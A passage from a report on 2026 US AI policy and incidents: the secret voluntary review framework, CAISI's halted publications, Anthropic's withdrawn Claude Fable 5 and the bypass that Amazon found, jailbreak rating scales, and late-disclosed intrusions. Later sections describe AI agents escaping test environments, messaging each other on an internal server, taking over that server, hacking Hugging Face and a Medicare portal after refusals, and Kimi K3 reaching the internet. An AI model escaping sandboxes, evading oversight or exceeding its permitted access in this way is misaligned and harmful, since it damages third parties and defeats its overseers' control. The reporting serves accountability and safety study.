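| 9 July | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |
| 24 July | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the framework | |
| 4 August | Officials go through the framework with companies | |

Officials did see some models in these two months. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6, and that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Testing therefore took place without the framework, but companies had no settled procedure to follow.

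Models that top Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, hold the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The three proposed review periods would equal the following shares of that time, taken as 49 days.

| Length of review | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% |
| 30 days | 61% |
| 90 days | 184% |

These percentages help explain why companies cared so much about the length of the review, but they do not show how much of its lead a company would lose. The lead begins when a model comes out, and the review happens before that. A company can also finish its own tests and prepare its system card during the review, so the review might delay the release by far less than 30 days. Some models keep their lead for much longer than the median. The index also measures general capability, while the order concerns hacking.

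The disadvantage of a voluntary review also depends on competitors, and is greatest for a company whose rivals decline to take part. If OpenAI alone had held GPT-5.6 Sol back for another 30 days, the model would have come out on 8 August, 15 days after Claude Opus 5 instead of 15 days before it. If Anthropic had also delayed Opus 5 by 30 days, Sol would still have come out 15 days before it.

A review also has to be long enough for the tests. By UK AISI's early estimates, 14 days would allow standard testing with some expert probing, but full red-teaming takes several weeks. A 90-day review would leave much more time for testing but less for defenders. If other companies could match Mythos Preview within six months, as Anthropic thought possible, the review would use up half of that time before any partner could start repairing software.

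### The halt to CAISI's reports

According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, which relied on unnamed sources, administration officials directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought CAISI was already doing the work that the order gave to a new group. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", with many agencies contributing.

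The pause continued into the autumn, although it should have ended in August if officials meant it to last only until the framework was ready. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research.

CAISI had begun to disclose less even before the order. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the agency was testing frontier models as before. The removal therefore affected companies and officials less than the public, which lost an official description of what the companies had agreed to.

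### CAISI's leadership, budget and legal standing

CAISI had three heads in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

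The agency is also small. Transformer put its funding for the year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. AP's figure of $10 million leaves out the loan. This is why UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding by Transformer's count and about eight times by AP's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff.

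CAISI's technical staff are widely respected, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But no law sets out CAISI's duties, and neither companies nor other agencies have to act on its advice. In June, CAISI tested one of Anthropic's newest models days before the government blocked access to it. According to Transformer, the tests seem to have had little influence on that decision, which followed a contest among senior officials, business leaders and Sacks. CAISI also played only a minor part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

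Transformer cited the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as further evidence that CAISI is weak. The cards list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found less, but it may also have given its findings to the companies on condition that they stay confidential, or tested for things that the system cards don't cover. CAISI has stopped publishing its own reports, so outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

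UK AISI also has no power to regulate companies, so legal authority can't fully explain the difference between the two. According to Transformer, the British institute has more influence inside its government because it works closely with other agencies and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both outcomes are possible, but without public reports, critics could not check the findings for interference.

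### The published evaluation of Kimi K3

Despite the halt, some results were still published. In July, CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary evaluation of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out offensive operations during the tests, according to a passage quoted in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

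This finding about refusals shows that Kimi K3 would attempt such work, but not how often it would succeed. Better refusals would offer limited protection because Moonshot AI released the model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers can run it privately and train the refusals away.

CAISI may have published this evaluation after the June instruction for several reasons. Kimi K3 was already public, so the testers had no unreleased product to protect. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models and publish evaluations of them where appropriate. UK AISI, which publishes many of its own results, was a partner in the evaluation. A report warning about a Chinese model also suits US policy better than one describing an American product's weaknesses. If officials apply the halt mainly to American models, the public will learn least about the models that most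 US organisations use.

CAISI seems to have narrowed what it published even on Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat and the letter's author, cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan had asked for work on both.

Khanna's letter also described an incident in August, after the two institutes' evaluation had come out, in which Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The security researcher who reported the escape attributed it to a lack of guardrails against cheating or escaping, which fits the institutes' finding that the model's safeguards were weak.

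### A finished framework that stayed private

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies beyond those three.

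The next day, White House staff went through the framework with industry representatives. The administration planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). American allies, researchers and other companies would have to guess how the process worked. Constantin pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials could therefore publish the procedure while keeping the tests secret.

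Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered frontier model had to be closed-source (meaning that its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a developer whose model was slightly behind the leaders could not easily tell whether the government would want to review it.

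Leaving out open models has a practical advantage, because the order has a model go to officials, then partners, then the public, which suits a product that a company can release in stages. But testing before release matters more for open models in one respect, because copies of open weights stay in circulation after someone finds a serious problem, while a company can withdraw a closed model or add new filters. Kimi K3 also suggests that open models can be dangerous enough to test. The order's voluntary reviews were never likely to reach a Chinese developer, but they could have covered American developers of open models.

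Smaller developers had a different complaint, which was that they had not seen the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the framework, and noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The advantage is real but hard to measure. A large company can plan its release around the government's review and suggest changes to rules that its smaller competitors have never read. A small company can ask officials whether its model is covered, but only if it knows enough about the process to ask.

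The NSA's deputy director discussed the testing programme in late August but did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta reported.

In early September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. The White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News, or by 13 October, when Conner listed questions that remained open. These included which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version had appeared by early December.

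### The request to make UK AISI wait

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's summary of a Politico report. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partner countries received them. The official added that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

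The executive order does not mention foreign governments. But if officials regard UK AISI as one of the "other trusted partners", the request follows the order's sequence of the US government first and partners second. The order presents that sequence as optional for developers, but a direct request from the White House is harder to decline, particularly for Anthropic, whose models the government had blocked in June.

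Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI but did not publicly attribute the decision to the White House. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Business Standard. British officials played down the effect and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

Earlier in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Britain had therefore not lost access to all new American models. The US official's account of the policy could still be accurate, because American agencies may have finished with Astra first.

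The request threatened to limit what the public learned, as well as what Britain learned. With CAISI no longer publishing, UK AISI was the main government source of public test results on American frontier models. If UK AISI got a model later, it would either have less time to test it before release or publish its findings later. Developers would also have less time to correct any weaknesses it found.

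On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The claim rested on one newspaper's report, but it is consistent with UK AISI's later testing of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. That testing does not establish whether US agencies tested the model first.

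### The case for secrecy and the objections to it

Some of the secrecy is justified. Published hacking tests would lose their value once companies had trained models on them. Hostile governments would learn from published thresholds which abilities worry American officials most. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help other people repeat the attack. Companies may also share more with the government if they trust it to protect their trade secrets.

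The official who defended the request concerning UK AISI also argued that a powerful model may reveal flaws in American government systems, and that officials want to repair these flaws before more people get access to the model. This argument supports a short delay for partners, but it is a weaker reason to withhold results once the model is on sale and the repairs are finished.

On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure. But he wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies build better tests (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for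 CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also valued CAISI's public warnings about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because they helped American businesses decide what to avoid.

Budd's proposal is compatible with most of the arguments for secrecy. The two institutes published selectively in 2024, reporting their methods and scores for o1 while UK AISI withheld its biology findings. CAISI could do the same with hacking tests, or describe a weakness only after the developer has fixed it.

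Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August in a letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. He asked for the specific reasons behind the changes of director, the removal of the agreement pages and the halt to CAISI's reports, and requested answers by 1 September. One of his questions referred to reports that the White House had "ousted" both Burns and Fall, but elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, which agrees with Bennet's account. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the White House forced out Burns than that it forced out Fall.

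The Congressional Research Service, which takes no side on policy, said in a 9 July briefing that the order's voluntary reviews could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if testers had too little time. A month later, the government reportedly excluded open models, which narrowed the definition in the way the briefing had described. The briefing also questioned the funding, because the order relied on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a new clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

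The briefing also warned that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for spies and criminals. Withholding this material from the public protects it from attackers only if the agencies' computers are secure. The briefing noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency. Publication of CAISI's reports had always depended on officials' willingness, so the administration could stop it without breaking any promise to the public.

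The administration has said little publicly in response, mainly Huston's remark in June and the August statement that the framework was complete. When AP asked about CAISI in November, the White House did not address its specific questions, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on risks. Budd and Khanna may have received private answers, but more than two months after Khanna's deadline, CAISI was still not publishing its research and had no permanent director.

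## Claude Fable 5 is withdrawn three days after release (June 2026)

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, and members of Project Glasswing, the company's program for security teams, got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on hacking work. Three days later the US government restricted both, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone.

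Anthropic had kept the earlier Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it lacked good enough filters, but it now considered its filters ready. These were separate AI systems that checked each exchange for work on hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported on release day that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

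With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody tried to bypass the filters in that test. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful requests that an outside partner sent one at a time, with and without 30 published bypass techniques. Testers also looked for a universal bypass, meaning one that works across most harmful requests. Participants in a bounty programme found none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one during a brief first test window. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the total effort at thousands of hours, counting the company's own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers.

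### From a phone call to an export order

Amazon was a Glasswing partner and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its release and found a bypass that gave them information usable in a cyberattack. They told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Fortune (2026) could not establish why Amazon ran the test or when it first contacted Anthropic. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

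On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

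Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Herrera and Nolan report that the company complained that officials had given no earlier sign that they saw the model's export as such a threat. Officials could still have called earlier about the bypass, so the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to.

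Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign citizen anywhere, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. President Trump had approved the restriction, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

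US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told other developers to consider whether they needed their own nationality checks.

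The government probably had other concerns besides the bypass. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

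### What each party had seen

| Party | Evidence it had by the evening of 12 June | What it received later |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its own report on the bypass | A part in reviewing the evidence with Anthropic |
| White House and Treasury | Amazon's report, Jassy's account and calls from other companies | Meetings with Anthropic's technical staff |
| Commerce Department | CAISI's tests of one of the models; how much of Amazon's evidence it had is unclear | The new safeguards, which CAISI tested |
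| Anthropic | A report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and a spoken description from officials | Two weeks of joint review with the government and Amazon |
| UK AISI | Its own results from before release | Unclear |
| The public | Anthropic's statement and press accounts from unnamed sources | Anthropic's summary of Amazon's report on 30 June |

Anthropic and the government were probably arguing about the same document on 12 June, but the company could not be sure. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic could therefore dispute Amazon's report but could not answer any other evidence officials might have had.

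Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not find out what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The company keeps records of all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect attacks, so it could have searched them for signs of the group if officials had asked.

The public got an incomplete account at first. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the model had identified a small number of minor, already known flaws. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that the model had in one case written code to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited.

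### Two ways of judging the same bypass

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when Anthropic used them to repeat the work in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but an outside expert had already reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained, and that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI.

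David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials called the export controls a last resort. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem.

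Anthropic's statement supports part of this account, since the company rejected the idea that a narrow bypass should lead to a recall. Whether it refused to repair the filter is less clear. Ninety minutes was very little time to train and test a new one, so the government's demand may have left withdrawal as the only practical option.

The two sides were also judging different things. Anthropic compared what had come through the filters with what anyone could get elsewhere. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern, because they did not exceed the level that Mythos had set. On that view, the danger was what the model could do without its filters, so a way past the filters was alarming even if the first things to come through were harmless.

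Both positions had weaknesses. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the work its filters should stop, which includes writing exploits. The demonstration code in Amazon's report therefore arguably got past a filter meant to block it, even though weaker models could produce the same code. The officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build them, so no current model could meet that standard.

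The government's legal authority was also in doubt. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet, and stood on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about future models. Amazon's report led to an export order about a day after Jassy's call, which gives other companies a reason to hesitate before sharing findings.

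### How testers could find no universal bypass

Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless requests so that they miss fewer dangerous ones, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It classed Amazon's finding as a minor bypass, which gets a request through the margin without reaching anything harmful. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one harmful behaviour, while a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them.

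Testers who find no universal bypass learn little about how many narrow ones exist. Suppose there are 100 harmful requests and 100 bypass techniques, and each technique works on only one request, a different one each time. Each technique then succeeds on 1% of the requests, so none is universal. Testers could correctly report that they had found no universal bypass, but someone who knew all 100 techniques could get an answer to every request.

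A universal bypass is still much more serious than a narrow one, because a real attack usually takes several steps. An attacker who needs a new bypass for each step works more slowly and gives the company more chances to notice. Anthropic said it expected narrow bypasses of Fable 5 to exist, aimed to make universal ones very hard to find, and relied on monitoring to catch people who succeeded.

The security non-profit FAR.AI calls a bypass universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject, such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts helped design.

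| Model | Universal bypasses found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

These results, published on 29 July, support Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were unusually strong. FAR.AI probably tested the repaired version of Fable 5, since the original had been on sale for only three days. By the 3/n rule, finding no universal attacks among 1,000 random ones is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The attacks combined techniques that were already public, so the test could not show how well the filters would block a new technique.

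FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. Anthropic did this in June when it said that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Such a comparison can show that safeguards have improved, but not whether they are good enough for a much more capable model.

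### The return of the models and the new filter

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiation had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and he allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to selected users. Zafar reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) that these users were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Anthropic describes them as US organisations.

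The version with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and fix security problems on its own initiative, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. The company also promised to give US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the testers and notify the government quickly of any significant bypass of the safeguards.

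By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts this figure is based on.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the agency's researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of American models, so the public has only Anthropic's account of this verdict. If that account is accurate, experts inside the Commerce Department came to think well of the same safeguards that had led the commerce secretary to restrict the model.

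If a filter fails 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting through at least once, unless monitoring catches them first. A filter trained on one reported technique may also be less effective against variations of it.

The new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which made the product less useful. Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained of tighter limits on coding and of blocked questions about basic biology. Anthropic said it would work on telling misuse apart from legitimate requests.

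### What the testing before release had missed

The public evidence doesn't support the idea that the episode happened because testers had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic had already called Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity, and weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report.

Another explanation is that testers missed a weakness in the safeguards. This is partly true, because Amazon's technique worked on the released product and Anthropic needed a new filter to stop it. Amazon found the technique within about two days of the release, whereas the earlier testers had worked for thousands of hours. Those testers may have been looking for something else, since the tests Anthropic described at launch concentrated on universal bypasses and plainly harmful requests. Amazon's finding lay on the border between defending software and attacking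 it. A larger set of borderline requests might have exposed the problem before release.

Earlier testers may also have seen similar results and thought them unimportant. By 12 June, Anthropic had received reports of several possible bypasses and considered all of them harmless or minor.

But both sides had reason to expect weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic had warned at launch that it was probably impossible to prevent every bypass. It had told the government about the planned release several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company. The two sides accepted the same basic facts but drew opposite conclusions, mostly because they had no agreed way to decide when a bypass is serious enough to justify withdrawing a product.

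A few more weeks of testing might have found Amazon's bypass before the release, but somebody would still have had to decide whether it justified a delay. Secret evidence could change this assessment, for instance if the government had proof that a hostile group was using the bypass to do things that other models could not.

### A common scale for rating bypasses

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a standard for rating bypasses. It soon published an early version, which scores each bypass on four criteria.

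| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

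The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets level 0.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would be rated level 0. An official who disagreed would have to argue that the bypass gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and both sides could test that claim by running the same requests on other models. The scale is less suited to the officials' other worry, that one hole in a very capable model's filters may mean there are more.

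Ratings under this system also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have received a high rating, but the same bypass would be rated zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the June bypass was minor, but objected that Anthropic was trying to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that gives bypasses like Amazon's the lowest rating, though a security team would also want to know how the model compares with others.

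Anthropic set up a programme that lets anyone report a hacking-related bypass of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can publish the bypass once they have agreed the timing with the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* called the programme unusually transparent, but noted that it does not pay for reports and excludes bypasses related to biological and chemical weapons.

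The Frontier Model Forum has since released a provisional first version of an industry-wide standard, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to Kumari's *Explained*. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria, which closely match those in Anthropic's draft, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak gets the highest score for capability gain if it leaves the model about as capable of carrying out attacks as one with no safeguards.

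The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum is an industry body, so even a final version would not bind the government that issued the June order.

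## Findings and incidents that became known late (April to October 2026)

The White House learned of Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release. Other findings and incidents of 2026 took weeks or months to reach the people they concerned. In four of the six cases below, AI models got into other organisations' computers without permission. Blank cells mean the information is unknown.

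| Case | Event | Developer or tester knew | Affected party told | Public told | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini models enter outside systems | May | | | About 19 September | |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
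| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (its source) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| UK AISI's test agents act against real people | 25–28 July | | | By about 7 August | |
| UK AISI's result on GPT-6 Astra | | | | 28 September | UK AISI |

These dates give the following disclosure lags, in days.

| Case | From event to affected party | From developer's knowledge to affected party | From event to public |
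|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (earliest incident) | 88–117 | 3 | 91–120 |
| Gemini | | | 111–141 |
| Medicare | 83 | At least 29 | 97 |
| Hugging Face | 9 | Less than 1 | 5 (the attack); 10 (its source) |
| UK AISI's July runs | | | About 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 25, from the start of the rollout |

The April and May cases have ranges because their exact days are unknown. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The gap between the intrusion and the notice was 83 days in both Australian and American time. Counting from the American date of the intrusion (18 June) to the Australian date of the notice (10 September) gives 84 because it mixes the two time zones.

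### Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI traced it

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, with some of the safeguards it uses in public products turned off. Agents running on the two models left the isolated test environment and, from 11 to 13 July, were inside the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data.

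In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents' activity made the server unavailable on 4 July. The next day, responders took it offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's maker on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The staff on call had known about the messages since the June alert, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents, who could have acted on them, did not yet know about them or see why they mattered.

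Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

After a new alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's network, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this exchange his favourite detail of the story. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably involved in the attack, and told the public the next day.

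People familiar with the investigation similarly told iTnews that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

OpenAI therefore disclosed the attack quickly once it knew, but had failed to detect it for nine days. The earlier signs make that failure harder to excuse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them as warnings that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response". It published this history on 26 August, three months after its own team first noticed the behaviour.

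An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used other people's exposed Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI found no connection between this and the July attack. But tracing the activity at the time and telling Hugging Face would have given it more than six weeks before the attack to look for similar behaviour.

#### What the outside reviewers could examine

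METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

That period covers the attack, so the public has an independent account of what the agents did. It does not cover the warnings of May and June, the decision to let the test continue, or the week in which OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone, so the public depends on OpenAI's own report for those events. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the report's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

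### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, American time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, using an internal model without the usual public safeguards. After several refusals, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. The portal holds data on matters such as spending. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) made the case public on 24 September. By then, investigators had found no sign that the agent had seen personal information.

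Documents that the government later gave to parliament make it possible to divide the 97 days between the intrusion and the announcement:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the incident |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI knew, but the Australian government did not |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 | The government checked the report and passed it upwards |

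OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review covered billions of test and training runs. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it somewhat earlier.

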